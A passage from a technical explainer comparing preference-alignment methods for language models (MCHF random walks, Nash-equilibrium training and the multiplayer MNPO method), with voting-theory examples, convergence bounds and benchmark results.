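When τ is small, the walk almost always moves to the strongest reply, so it goes from A to C to B and back to A. It spends a third of its time at each response, whatever the size of the margins. B beats the resulting uniform policy 57% of the time. The urn process from voting theory is also random, but it reaches a maximal lottery because both balls in each comparison come from the urn, whereas MCHF draws its candidates from a fixed reference.

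The walk can also spend little time at a Condorcet winner. Suppose 51% of judges rank W first and the rest rank it last, and that the judges' rankings of A, B and C produce Condorcet's even cycle, with each response beating the next two-thirds of the time. From A, the walk is much more likely to move to the response that beats A 67% of the time than to W, which beats it 51% of the time. It also leaves W easily, because W barely beats the others. With a uniform reference, the walk is at W 17% of the time at τ = 0.1 and less than 0.1% at τ = 0.01. The penalised equilibrium gives W a probability of 27% at τ = 0.1 and 48% at τ = 0.01, rising to 100% as the penalty disappears. This problem doesn't arise with the five-voter table, where the walk is at B 56% of the time at τ = 0.1 and over 99.9% at τ = 0.01.

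### When the walk and the equilibrium agree

Koriyama and Liang prove a general result that explains why the two methods agree at τ = 1. Suppose U(y, y') is the sum of a term that depends only on y and a term that depends only on y'. The y term cancels when the move probabilities are scaled to add up to 1, so the next response doesn't depend on the current one. The walk therefore reaches its long-run distribution in one step, and that distribution is an RLHF policy. Under Bradley-Terry, U has this form when it is the log-odds, because it then equals r(y') − r(y).

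Let s be the largest error in the best approximation of this kind. It measures how far U is from being additive, and for the three-response cycle it is 0.2/τ. As s approaches zero, the difference between the walk and the penalised equilibrium shrinks faster than s. The first step from the reference nearly reproduces an RLHF policy whose reward is each response's average U, and the second step adds most of the correction for cycles. A third step may therefore add little when preferences are only mildly cyclic.

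The same number limits how long the walk takes to settle. Each step multiplies the distance to the long-run distribution by at most

min(1 − e^(−2s), s),

where the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. In the three-response cycle, the limit is 0.2 at τ = 1, so convergence is very fast. At τ = 0.1 the limit is 0.98, which guarantees very little, although the walk actually settles much faster than that.

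Koriyama and Liang checked the approximation on a simulated table of 20 responses, where the walk and the equilibrium nearly matched. They did not train a language model, and they left analysis of the method's voting axioms to future work.

Unlike the equilibrium, MCHF requires a way to sample a good reply to any given response y. One could draw candidates y' from the reference model and accept each with probability exp((P(y' ≻ y) − 1)/τ). In the three-response cycle at τ = 0.1, a step from B would then take 118 candidates on average. A trained follower would take less computation but would only be approximate. MCHF also requires a reference policy and a positive τ, because at τ = 0 the walk goes round the cycle forever.

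MCHF has no opponent to update. Once the sampler exists, the developer only has to apply it repeatedly. With Nash-MD, the developer has to keep retraining the policy and sampling from a mixture of two models, but the finished model generates its answer in one pass.

### Playing against several opponents

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* that training against a single opponent can make a policy oscillate and explore too narrowly. In their method, MNPO, each of n policies competes against the other n − 1. They describe the payoff in two ways, and the equilibrium depends on which one applies.

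The training update uses the average of a policy's separate win rates against each opponent, but this doesn't change the answer. If no player can gain by switching policies, each player's payoff is at least what any rival policy q would get against the same opponents. The players' payoffs add up to n/2, because the two win rates in each pair add up to 1. If q replaced each player in turn, its payoffs would add up to n times its win rate against the average of all n policies, because each player is an opponent of the n − 1 others. This total is at most n/2, so q's win rate against the average policy is at most 1/2, which makes the average policy a maximal lottery.

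The half-win guarantee holds in this version for any number of players. If there is only one maximal lottery, every player must use it. Each payoff is exactly 1/2, so the average of any player's opponents is also a maximal lottery. These averages must therefore all be equal, which is possible only if all the policies are the same. MNPO therefore gives B for the five-voter table and probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for the three-response cycle. With a KL penalty, a solution in which all players use the same policy satisfies the same equation as in the two-player game.

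The formal objective instead rewards a policy when its response beats the whole group at once, so n identical policies each win with probability 1/n. The three-response table doesn't determine this game, because it doesn't show how judges choose among three responses. The five-voter table includes full rankings, so suppose there are three players and a random voter picks a favourite from their responses, with ties split evenly. If two players give B, the third wins 1/3 of the time by also giving B but 40% of the time by giving R, so always giving B is no longer an equilibrium.

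Instead, each player gives R with probability r and B with probability b, such that both earn the same:

0.4b² + 0.4rb + r²/3 = 0.6r² + 0.6rb + b²/3.

This simplifies to b = 4r, so the players give R 20% of the time and B 80%. G does worse than either. As the number of players grows, the mixture approaches the 40–60 split of first choices, so comparing whole groups moves the answer towards proportional shares. It also removes the guarantee of winning at least half the time against any opponent, since always giving B beats the three-player mixture 52% of the time.

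### What MNPO does in practice

If all the players start from the same model, the MNPO update keeps them identical. The number of players then cancels out, leaving self-play. Wu and colleagues instead train a version that uses earlier checkpoints of one model as the other players. But the judge compares only pairs of responses from the current model. The earlier checkpoints enter the loss through the probabilities they assign to those responses, so they act more like a blend of reference policies than like opponents.

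Wu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B for three rounds, with GPT-5-mini as the judge in the final tests.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2% | 45.0% |
| DPO | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% |
| MNPO | 57.3% | 52.3% |

MNPO also stayed ahead of INPO on AlpacaEval when GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 were the judges. Going from two players to three raised its score on that benchmark from 54.3% to 57.3%, but a fourth player added only 0.15 points. Wu and colleagues classify INPO as a three-player method, with the current model and the reference as the other players, so MNPO's gain over it must come from something other than a third player, such as the choice of checkpoints or the tuned weights on them. The gain can't come from handling cycles in the training preferences, because a single reward model produced them. MNPO was also one of the few methods to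 score above zero on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but its 3.3% is one problem out of 30.

A second version trains three policies at once, each with its own reward model. They scored between 56.0% and 59.6% on AlpacaEval. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this version has no convergence guarantee, because the players' payoffs no longer add up to a constant. The half-win guarantee fails as well. With two players, suppose the first player's judge always prefers x to y and the second's always prefers y to x. If the first player gives x and the second gives y, neither can do better by changing, because each already wins every comparison according to its own judge. Yet each policy loses every comparison according to the other player's judge.
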